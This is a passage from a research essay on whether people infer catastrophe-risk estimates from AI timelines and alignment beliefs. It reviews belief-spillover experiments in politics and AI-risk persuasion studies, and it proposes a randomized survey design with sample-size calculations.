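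The change in November was larger. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the project's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

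These records are valuable because they include people's reasons. In April, for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. A shorter doubling time is evidence about T but has no obvious bearing on how hard alignment is.

There appears to be no comparable public series of the same forecasters' estimates of catastrophe on the same dates. Kokotajlo argued in the LessWrong discussion that timelines and p(doom) should be heavily correlated, so by his argument his p(doom) should have fallen somewhat in 2025 and risen in 2026, other things being equal. A p(doom) that followed timelines in both directions would be better evidence that it was inferred from them than one that followed them in only one direction. Even then, forecasters who work together and share a model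 would not count as independent cases.

The wording of a risk estimate can also make beliefs about timelines and danger appear to change together when only the timeline has changed. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, whenever it arrives, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within two years. If they change their predicted arrival date from 2035 to 2027, their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises from zero to 20%, although they think AGI is as dangerous as before. Reports of what well-known researchers believe can have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. A takeover that soon requires short timelines, so we can't tell from this report whether Christiano's estimate of the total risk has changed.

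### Events as natural experiments

Researchers sometimes treat a sudden event as a natural experiment. They compare people's beliefs before and after it to see whether a change in one belief carried over to another. This works only if the event directly affects only one of the two beliefs.

The surge of public attention to AI risk in September 2026 does not meet that condition, because people who started following the subject then could encounter claims about timelines, control and extinction all at once. Suppose the news directly raised T by 0.5 standard deviations and C by 0.3. A researcher who assumed that it acted only on T would calculate a spillover of 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, when the true spillover was zero. Comparing individuals would not help, because people who followed the news closely would change more on both beliefs than people who ignored it. The changes would then correlate even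 without any spillover.

Random intercepts don't solve this either, because they account only for stable differences between people, and the news changes over time. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) lists external shocks and changing information environments among the influences that panel models fail to remove.

METR's November report was narrower, covering the speed of AI research at one company, but it could also have alarmed people directly.

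The response to the report does suggest a better test. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it is evidence about the automation of AI research and says nothing about whether automated research will soon lead to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually doubt that second step, so they have no reason to change their view of it. If a survey had asked about this step *before* the report came out, inference would predict that timelines and estimates of catastrophe both rose mainly among people who accepted it. If estimates of catastrophe rose just as much among people who rejected it, direct alarm would be a better explanation. (Tadepalli's own view also moved back somewhat. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, and grew less comfortable with that position after more reflection.)

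The best event for testing whether people infer C from T would change their timelines without giving them another reason to expect catastrophe. In early 2026, METR issued a new version of its measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, which showed a faster trend than the old version. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this as one reason for shortening their timelines. A revised measurement contains no new disaster, resignation or warning, so if it also raised people's estimates of catastrophe, inference from T would be the most likely reason. However, few people outside the field would notice the revision, and its effect on C might be too small to detect.

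An event of almost this kind occurred during Wave 8 of LEAP. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark. Mythos could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert in the survey had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Researchers could compare panelists who answered before 8 May with those who answered after it. However, the second group would include only the last few days of responses, and people who answer late may differ from those who answer promptly.

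## When one political belief is changed, do related beliefs follow?

Events that change only one belief are rare, so some researchers create the change themselves. They write a message about one subject, show it to a randomly chosen part of their sample and check whether beliefs about related subjects change too. Most of this work is about politics, where opinions on taxes, health care and religion often correlate, and the possible reasons are much the same as for AI risk beliefs. The political experiments are large, and one includes people who follow the subject for a living.

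### What each result can rule out

Coppock and Green set out what such an experiment can show. Their argument involves a message M about one issue, the target belief X that M addresses, a non-target belief Y about another issue, and a belief system S. S is whatever binds X and Y together, from an ideology to concern for the interests of some group. Researchers can measure X and Y but not S. Coppock and Green make three assumptions:

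- Researchers assign M at random, so nothing about a person affects whether they see it.
- There are no loops. S can affect X and Y but they cannot affect S, and X can affect Y but Y cannot affect X.
- If S affects one of the two beliefs, it affects both. Something that affected only one would not be a belief system.

This leaves six possible arrows: M → S, M → X, M → Y, S → X, S → Y and X → Y. S → X and S → Y are either both present or both absent, so there are five independent choices and 2⁵ = 32 diagrams. Coppock and Green's *Supplementary Materials* (2020) sort the diagrams by the result each would produce.

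| What the message changes | Diagrams that fit | Of these, M works through S |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 3 | 0 |
| Y only | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |

Coppock and Green call beliefs dynamically constrained only if a message (M) changes them through a shared disposition (S). If the message changes the target belief (X) but not the related belief (Y), three of the diagrams remain possible. None of the three has a path from M through S to the beliefs, and none has an arrow from X to Y, which would represent direct inference. But in one of them, S produces both beliefs and M does not affect S, so we would expect the message to change only X even though the beliefs share a cause.

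The count also shows why Coppock and Green treat a change in both beliefs as inconclusive. Of the 17 diagrams that fit, ten have an arrow from X to Y, eight have a path through S, and some have both. In the remaining three, M affects X and Y separately, and neither affects the other.

The argument has two limits. If a message about X changes only X, that result cannot test whether people derive X from Y. Testing that requires a second experiment with a message about Y. The diagrams also show each arrow as either present or absent, but a real experiment gives an estimate with a margin of error, so a weak effect can look like no effect.

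### The op-ed experiment

For their main test, Coppock and Green randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. One piece argued for funding transport through user fees, one for a flat tax, and one for replacing the veterans' health system with private insurance, while the fourth defended Wall Street. All four were libertarian and shared the theme of government waste and interference in markets. Someone who took that general lesson from one piece should have become more sceptical of government on the other three issues. Everyone then answered 16 questions, four on each issue.

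The experiment ran three times, with 3,001 workers on Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small tasks), 2,181 "elites" (congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance), and 2,524 people recruited through the survey company Lucid.

| | Online workers | Elites | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, questions on the same issue | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Correlation, questions on different issues | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
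| Effect on the target issue (standard deviations) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.245 |
| Effect on the other issues (standard deviations) | 0.004 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Spillover, as a share of the target effect | 0.8% | 6.4% | −9.4% |
| 95% interval for the spillover | −8.1% to 8.7% | −25.7% to 26.2% | −24% to 5% |

Of the 48 effects on target questions, 39 were statistically significant. Of the 144 effects on non-target questions, nine were significant, about two more than expected by chance, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests. The article gives the pooled spillover as 1.4% of the direct effect, but *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects this to −1.7%, with an interval from −8% to 6%, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

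Whether this rules out inference depends on how much spillover inference would have produced, which we can estimate roughly from the correlations. Random error weakens the correlations within an issue and between issues alike, so dividing the between-issue correlation by the within-issue correlation estimates how strongly the underlying attitudes correlate. For the online workers, this is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. Suppose this correlation arose entirely because people infer, for example, their view of the flat tax from their view of Wall Street. The Wall Street piece would then change views of the flat tax by 20% as much as it changes views of Wall Street, and the flat tax piece would not change views of Wall Street. The experiment tests every pair of issues in both directions, so the average spillover would be about 10%. For the elites, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.22 / 0.39 =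 0.56 and an average spillover of about 28%.

Both figures lie just above the top of the intervals in the table. The network of mutual influence described earlier predicts the full 20% and 56%, which the data clearly exclude. So inference probably does not explain all of the correlation in either group, but it could explain half. The Lucid sample adds little because it showed no correlation between issues. The elites are the closest match to AI experts, but their result is the least precise.

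### Issues with closer links

A reader can accept that Amtrak wastes money without changing their mind about income tax, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related issues. In their second study, they asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954 people.

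Four later questions covered marriage licences for same-sex couples, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and two kinds of school prayer. Answers to all five questions correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but seven of the eight estimated spillovers (four in each survey) were not significant. The eighth was small and in the opposite direction to the one expected, with people who had read about religious employers slightly less willing to excuse officials from issuing licences.

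However, the extra words may not have changed anyone's beliefs. A person can think that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers do not, and each version of the question brings out one half of that view. If no belief changed, no change could have spread to related beliefs.

The same problem affects another experiment in the supplementary materials, which asked about spending on either "welfare" or "aid to the poor". The word "welfare" considerably lowered support for spending. It also lowered agreement that the government should reduce income differences, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale in one survey and 0.12 in the other. Neither fall in agreement was significant on its own, and Coppock and Green conclude that there was little or no spillover. But averaging the two, with more weight on the larger survey, gives a significant fall of 0.15 points, with a standard error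 of 0.06. In standard deviations, that is about a tenth of the effect on support for spending. This is one comparison among many, so the result could be chance, but the experiment does not clearly show that there was no spillover.

Coppock and Green's third study reanalysed and repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White. Participants saw one of two graphs of the same data on American income inequality. The line looked almost flat on one graph, whose vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, and steep on the other, whose axis covered only the range of the data. In the original experiment, 66% of those who saw the steep graph agreed that inequality had increased dramatically, compared with 39% of those who saw the flat one, and the replication found a similar difference. Those who saw the steep graph rated the economic system as only slightly less fair, though learning that inequality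 is soaring might be expected to lower such ratings. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, and neither was significant.

These averages are small partly because the graph changed few people's minds. In the two surveys combined, perceived fairness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, and about a quarter of respondents changed their answer about inequality. If only those people revised their view of fairness, they revised it by an average of 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 standard deviations, which is substantial. The margin of error for that estimate runs from no change to almost 0.9. On Trump and White's broader scale, which measured whether people think American society as a whole is fair, the fall was small but statistically significant. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no inference to quite a lot.

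### Pointing out the connection

People may fail to adjust a related belief because they don't notice the connection. Coppock and Green tested a version of this in their second study. Their surveys asked people whether they preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether federal spending on education should rise or fall. The two answers conflicted for 30% of people in the original survey and 24% in the replication. A random half of these people were shown a note pointing out the conflict and were asked about education again. Everyone then gave their views on five other areas of spending, including defence and foreign aid.

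Among those who preferred smaller government, the note reduced support for spending on the other five areas by 0.17 points in the original and 0.15 in the replication, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (raise all five). Their averages without the note were 0.32 and 0.23, so the note removed more than half of their support for higher spending. The results for people who preferred larger government went in the expected direction but came from only 26 respondents in the original and 111 in the replication.

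This is the clearest sign in these studies that people can make their opinions consistent. It may also show that they dislike looking inconsistent to a researcher. Coppock and Green suggest that something similar explains why elites hold more consistent opinions without spontaneously adjusting them. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise politicians who depart from the party's ideas. If so, social pressure produces the correlation between politicians' positions, and they need not infer one from another.

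Turgut Keskintürk's explanation for the missing spillover is that searching one's memory for related beliefs takes effort. In his model, described in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a person adjusts a related belief only if

λ × (gap between the beliefs)² > c × k

Here λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, k is the effort of the search, and c is the share of that effort that remains after a hint (1 if there is no hint). Without a hint, someone with λ = 1 and k = 0.05 whose two beliefs are 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the related belief alone, because the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.05. A hint that halves the effort lowers the right side to 0.025, so they adjust the related belief.

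Keskintürk tested this on 2,414 Americans in five groups. One group saw the steep inequality graph and another saw an animation about social mobility. Two more groups each saw one of these, followed by a sentence saying that some experts think inequality and mobility may be linked. The fifth was a control group. All the treatments changed the beliefs they targeted, but none had a significant effect on beliefs about the other subject. With the added sentence, the estimates went in the expected direction but were, in his words, "highly imprecise".

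With five equal groups of about 480 people, the experiment would reliably detect only spillovers of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. The hint, a sentence after the inequality graph, also did not say whether more inequality means more mobility or less, so a reader could accept it without knowing which way to adjust their view of mobility. Most participants, when shown their own answers on inequality and mobility, called them consistent. Coppock and Green's note, by contrast, told people that two of their own answers conflicted.

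### A possible exception

Coppock and Green name one experiment in which a change did spread. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers in South Florida spoke with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider how it resembled what transgender people experience. A comparison group had a conversation about recycling. In the two groups combined, 501 people came to the door. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the greater acceptance lasted at least three months.

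According to Coppock and Green, the conversations also changed opinions on gay rights, but Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, list the same experiment among those with limited evidence of spillover. Broockman and Kalla's article focuses on transgender people and leaves open whether the approach would work for other groups. Even a clear effect on gay rights would not show that people inferred one opinion from the other, because a memory of being judged for being different applies as directly to gay people as to transgender people.

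Three days and three weeks after the conversations, Broockman and Kalla found no more support for a law against discrimination than in the comparison group. They suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know the word "transgender", so at six weeks they added a definition to the question, and a difference of 0.36 points appeared on a seven-point scale. The canvassers had discussed the law, so this was not strictly spillover, but it shows that a survey can miss a real effect if respondents don't understand what a question is about.

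### What spillover and its absence imply

If a message changes only the belief it targets, people are probably not currently inferring their other beliefs from that one. The result would fit equally well if the beliefs came from a fixed temperament or were learned as a set from a party or profession. It would also fit if people once inferred the other beliefs from the targeted one but remember only the conclusions, and keep them when they give up the original reason.

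The result may also depend on which belief the message targets. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), adding a stance on a trade treaty or a tax reform to an argument about abortion or transgender rights made little difference to its persuasiveness. The paper's explanation is that moral opinions are anchored in people's identity, while opinions on complex economic policies are easier to change. If someone's expectation of an AI catastrophe were part of their identity in this way, changing their view of timelines might not change that expectation, even if the view had originally come from it.

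When related beliefs *do* change, it is hard to tell whether people inferred the new beliefs from the first change or the message changed a disposition underlying them all. For example, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed with the language model GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it using evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief in that theory fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, on a 100-point scale. Average belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell, by 3.05 points, or 18% of the effect on the theory discussed. Some participants had chosen a theory much like one of the 15, but that could explain only about 0.3 points of the fall.

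Most of those theories had little to do with the one discussed, so people are very unlikely to have concluded that one was false because another was. More plausibly, the conversation made them warier of conspiracy theories in general, or of the sources they had trusted. Either would be a change in S in the earlier diagrams.

Comparing two messages can help separate these explanations. Suppose a dry statistical report and a frightening story each raise the target belief by 0.4 standard deviations, but the report raises a related belief by 0.1 and the story raises it by 0.3. If the messages affected the related belief only by changing the target belief, both would have raised it by the same amount. The story must therefore have also affected it in another way, such as by causing general alarm.

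### Do the null results carry over to other beliefs?

Weak messages are one reason for caution. Expressing spillover as a share of the target effect partly corrects for a weak message, but the estimate becomes less precise, as it did for the elites. If Keskintürk's model is right, halving the gap between two beliefs cuts the pressure to adjust to a quarter, so small changes might produce no spillover at all. Costello and colleagues moved their target by 1.15 standard deviations, nearly three times the largest average effect of the op-eds, and did find spillover. However, their experiment differs in too many other ways to show that strength was the reason.

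Coppock and Green also suggest that the people who are easiest to persuade may be those whose opinions have the fewest connections. People with tightly connected beliefs might resist the message altogether, in which case the experiment wouldn't show how changing one of their beliefs affects the others. Trying repeatedly to persuade the same respondents, until nearly all of them have changed their minds at least once, would help test this.

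The evidence is mixed on how closely two issues must be related for a change of opinion on one to affect the other. Hopkins and Mummolo gave 3,318 Americans arguments about terrorism, crime, health care or economic stimulus, then asked about federal spending on all four. They paired terrorism with crime because both arguments were about security, and health care with stimulus because both were about distrust of government. The crime argument affected opinion on terrorism spending, and the health care argument affected opinion on stimulus spending, but the other two arguments had no detectable spillover. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in the experiments described earlier, also found that most of the change was in beliefs close to the targeted one. People may therefore infer one belief from another when the two are closely related, even if inference does not connect all the beliefs in an ideology.

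The objection that the follow-ups were too short is weaker. Coppock and Green questioned the elites again after ten days, and the online workers after ten days and after a month. The effects on target issues had faded somewhat but were still significant, and the effects on other issues were still close to zero. McGuire's students became more consistent within a week just from thinking about related statements, so a month should have been long enough to see a similar effect.

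How much people think about a message may matter more than how much time they have. In *Extended Persuasion*, Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) asked 213 students to list good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet, and later asked for their opinion of overweight people. Attitudes to the diet predicted that opinion only among students who had listed many points. This is weak evidence, because the task did not significantly change opinions of overweight people, and students who list more points may differ in other ways. A second experiment, on coffee and chocolate, varied how much people could think by having them memorise a short or a long number. Again, more thought went with more indirect change. Experts who have spent years on a question may therefore adjust related beliefs more than someone who skims an op-ed, although the elites in Coppock and Green's study showed no sign of doing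 so.

The most important difference is between policy preferences and factual premises. A person can want both a flat tax and a generous health service for veterans without contradiction. But if someone expects a catastrophe *because* they think AGI is near, and then becomes convinced that it is decades away, they have to lower their estimate of the risk or find another reason for it. Even the experiments on inequality don't match this case well, because whether the economic system is fair depends on values as well as facts, and inequality can rise without any change in social mobility.

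In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), participants described an issue they had strong views on and the beliefs central to those views. A language model then wrote a factual argument against one of these central beliefs, or against a relevant belief that the person had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, but arguing against a central belief changed the person's overall view more, and for longer.

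This suggests that people's conclusions depend to some degree on the reasons they give, and that those reasons are not just justifications they found afterwards. Another possible explanation is that an argument against someone's main reason bears more directly on the conclusion itself. Either way, if a researcher chooses one premise for everybody, some participants will rely on it and many won't, so the average spillover will understate how much the premise matters to those who do.

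## When one belief about AI is changed, do the others follow?

Researchers have also tried to change people's views of AI, using headlines, articles, a public talk and short written arguments. None of these studies measured timelines (T), alignment difficulty (A) and catastrophe (C) together, but they show how much a message can change people's views and what tends to go wrong. Most participants did not work on AI, except in Field's reading trial, which was too small to show whether a change in one belief spread to others.

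### Warnings about extinction and other harms

The largest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in content.

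Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that asking about capability might mix up likelihood and impact, so the later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines relative to the control group, in scale points.

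| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate risks, impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the two effects on existential risks and the +0.18 effect in February were significant. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the headlines did not consistently distract anyone.

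The capability ratings also suggest a good deal of spillover. In February, concern about immediate risks rose 64% as much as concern about existential risks (0.18 / 0.28). In June it rose 48% as much, but that figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 88%, even ignoring the error in the effect on existential risks. By contrast, Coppock and Green's op-eds had almost no effect on other issues.

Some people may have reasoned that an AI powerful enough to escape human control could also spread a lot of misinformation. The headlines might also have made AI seem more powerful or more frightening in general, and comparison with the control group can't rule this out because that group read nothing about AI. If the headlines about benefits also raised ratings of immediate risks, a general impression of power would be the better explanation. Anyone can check this in the data Hoes and Gilardi have published.

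A factor analysis placed existential and immediate risks on different factors. This counts against a single outlook behind both, but people could still have two related outlooks that the same message can change. Both ratings are about harm, so the experiments show how one kind of fear affects another, but not whether people derive either fear from beliefs about timelines or alignment.

### The talk at Harvard

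In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes talking with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and about 13 minutes answering audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event.

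Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

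| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to Kestin's questions, such as whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. A survey question on alignment difficulty would have helped to test this, because if the explanation is right, those two people should also have come to think alignment is easier.

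People who raised their estimate also tended to become more confident in it, with a correlation of 0.29 between the two changes. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. Part of the correlation arises because newcomers changed more on both measures. Familiarity correlated at −0.38 with the change in estimates and at −0.24 with the change in confidence, which accounts for 0.38 × 0.24 = 0.09 of the 0.29. Among equally familiar people, the correlation would be about 0.22. Confidence is also not a premise from which people could infer their estimate, and someone can become surer that catastrophe is likely either by working through the argument or by spending an hour with a speaker who is sure of it.

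The survey did not ask about T or A, but adding those questions would not have been enough to show that people inferred one belief from another. Soares argued for several claims, and each could change the corresponding belief directly. If A and C had both risen, people might have accepted his argument about alignment and inferred the conclusion from it. They might equally have accepted the conclusion first and then found the argument more convincing, or trusted him on everything.

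The event also had no control group. Some people would have chosen a different range the second time whatever they had heard, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers. A control group at a talk on another subject would account for the changes people would have made anyway, but only partly for the social pressure, because its speaker would not have spent an hour arguing for a high number.

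### Experiments with narrower messages

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), comes closest to changing only T. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 Americans into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, by 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth was a control group.

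Reading any of the three messages made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment, but shorter timelines did not generally worry them more than longer ones. Shorter timelines also did not increase support for retraining or a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 message significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it was the most believable.

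This is weak evidence that people don't infer danger from timelines, because the messages hardly changed people's views on when job losses would occur. If beliefs about timelines stay the same, forward inference predicts that worry will too. An experiment on spillover therefore has to show first that its message changed the target belief.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

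One of the eleven was a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates. Small details of the survey's design affected answers more than the arguments did. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. People also changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. The survey asked only about C, so it can't show whether an argument worked by changing a premise.

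In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured several beliefs at once. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and compared their answers before and after reading.

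The results are Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For readers' views of AI's overall effect on society, the factor was about 147,000 in favour of a change. For confidence in safety testing, which is fairly close to A, it was 37 in favour of a change. For a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, it was 7 in favour of *no* change. That measure included forecasts of whether AI will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, so it is partly about T. The results for loss of human control were inconclusive.

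The uneven pattern is interesting because a change in one general outlook should have affected all of these beliefs. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the later questions invited more sceptical answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the Doomsday group's changes with those of the other 718 participants, who answered the same questions but read neutral texts about AI, would largely solve this problem.

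Tests of which messages people prefer cannot show whether changing one belief changes others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. The study did not measure whether the messages changed any beliefs.

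### A more decisive experiment

To find out whether people infer one belief from another, researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups. The first reads an argument that advanced AI will come soon, the second reads an argument that alignment is hard, and the third reads a message that addresses only the probability of catastrophe. The fourth, the control group, reads a text of the same length on an unrelated subject. Everyone answers questions on T, A and C before reading, immediately afterwards and several weeks later.

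The message about C is the hardest to write, because most reasons for expecting a catastrophe are premises. One solution is to report what other people think without explaining why. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Experimenters could truthfully tell one group that the average estimate was 16%, and another that at least half of the estimates were 5% or lower. The median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was 11%, so the two messages should move a typical person's estimate in opposite directions.

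Expert opinions may not influence people's beliefs much. An argument from expert opinion did worst among the arguments in AI Impacts' survey. A reader suggested that the argument's example of 5% had led people with higher estimates to lower them.

The question about C should cover the ten years after AGI arrives. If it used a fixed deadline such as 2035, people who came to expect AGI sooner would give higher answers even if they thought it no more dangerous than before.

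Suppose that each message raises the belief it targets by 0.3 standard deviations, and that any inference carries 20% of that change, or 0.06, over to another belief. We would expect 20% if a premise correlated with C at 0.4 and inference accounted for half of that correlation. The explanations then predict the following changes in the other two beliefs, compared with the control arm.

| Message about | Forward inference | Reverse inference | Fixed disposition | Disposition that messages can change |
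|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines (T) | C +0.06, A unchanged | A and C unchanged | A and C unchanged | A and C +0.06 |
| Alignment (A) | C +0.06, T unchanged | T and C unchanged | T and C unchanged | T and C +0.06 |
| Catastrophe (C) | T and A unchanged | T and A +0.06 | T and A unchanged | T and A +0.06 |

Under mutual adjustment, the messages about the premises, T and A, raise C, and the message about C raises both premises. A message about one premise barely changes the other, because the effect has to pass through C and shrinks to 4% of its original size (20% of 20%), or 0.012.

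The effects of T and A on each other help to distinguish inference from a general change of mood. If the message about T raises A, the cause could be either, since short timelines leave less time for alignment research. But hard alignment gives people little reason to expect advanced AI sooner, so if the message about alignment shortens their timelines, it has probably made them gloomier about AI in general.

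If nothing spreads in any arm, the experiment can't tell a fixed disposition from beliefs learned as a set or from a response style.

### Messages that affect more than one belief

The main threat to this design is that an argument about timelines usually also contains information about alignment. For example, the claim that AI agents can now do a day's work without supervision is a reason to expect AGI soon, but it also suggests that people are supervising these systems less, which might directly raise A and C. If the message raised C by 0.06 in this way, researchers would find a 20% spillover even if nobody inferred anything from timelines.

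Pretesting can remove the worst messages. A separate group reads each text and says whether it states or implies anything about how controllable AI is. Asking them whether the text changed their own view of controllability would be a mistake, because people who infer A from T would say yes and researchers would then throw out good messages.

Adding arms that argue in the opposite direction helps separate the effect of inference from alarm caused by reading about AI at all. Suppose inference raises C by 0.06 after an argument for short timelines and lowers it by 0.06 after an argument for long ones, while alarm adds 0.04 after either text. C then changes by +0.10 in one arm and −0.02 in the other. Half the difference is 0.06, the effect of inference, and the average is 0.04, the effect of alarm. This method doesn't work if the emotional effect also reverses with the argument, as it might if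 rapid progress sounds dangerous and slow progress sounds safe.

Researchers can also test several arguments for the same premise, such as arguments from trends in computing power, the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasters' predictions. As with the dry report and the frightening story described earlier, if one argument raises C by an unusually large share of its effect on T, it must be affecting C in some way other than through T. But distinguishing a rise of 0.15 in C from the expected 0.06 would take about 1,940 people per arm. Even with that many people, all the arguments could share a flaw, because it is hard to argue for short timelines without making AI sound powerful.

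We can use people's earlier answers to run the kind of check suggested above for METR's November report. Someone who thinks alignment is easy has little reason to fear catastrophe more if AGI comes sooner, so under forward inference the message about timelines should raise C mainly among people who already think alignment is hard. If the whole effect occurred in the half of the sample scoring higher on A, C would rise by 0.12 in that half and not at all in the other. Alarm might also be stronger among people who are already worried, which could produce a similar pattern, so this check works best alongside the opposite-direction arms.

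Finally, the survey should include risks unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid impact. If an argument about AI timelines makes people more worried about asteroids, it has affected their general mood or their use of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi asked some questions of this kind, including how important people thought other social issues were.

### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each arm to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

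n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With a direct effect of 0.3 and a spillover of 20%, d is 0.06 and n is about 4,360 per arm, so four arms would need over 17,000 people. Detecting the direct effect takes only about 175 people per arm. An experiment can be large enough to show that a message is persuasive and still be 25 times too small to detect any spillover. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their June sample equally, each group had 1,200 people, enough to detect effects of about 0.11 or larger.

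Better designs reduce the number considerably. Using two arms with messages that push in opposite directions doubles the difference in C, from 0.06 to 0.12, if the messages are equally effective in both directions. Using people's answers from before the message also helps. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between those answers and the ones given afterwards.

| Comparison | Only later answers | With earlier answers |
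|---|---|---|
| One message against the control arm | 4,360 per arm | 1,570 per arm |
| Two messages in opposite directions | 1,090 per arm | 390 per arm |

A full experiment that pushes each of the three beliefs in both directions and includes a control arm would need about 2,750 people in the best case. It would need about 50% more to test all six possible spillovers (T to C, C to T and so on) and correct for the number of tests.

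An estimate of zero spillover also has to be precise to count as evidence for a fixed disposition. With 4,360 people per arm, and if the analysis doesn't use their earlier answers, the margin of error is about 0.04 standard deviations, or 14% of the direct effect. An estimate of zero would then rule out the assumed spillover of 20% of the direct effect, but not a spillover of 10%.

### AI dialogues as a stronger treatment

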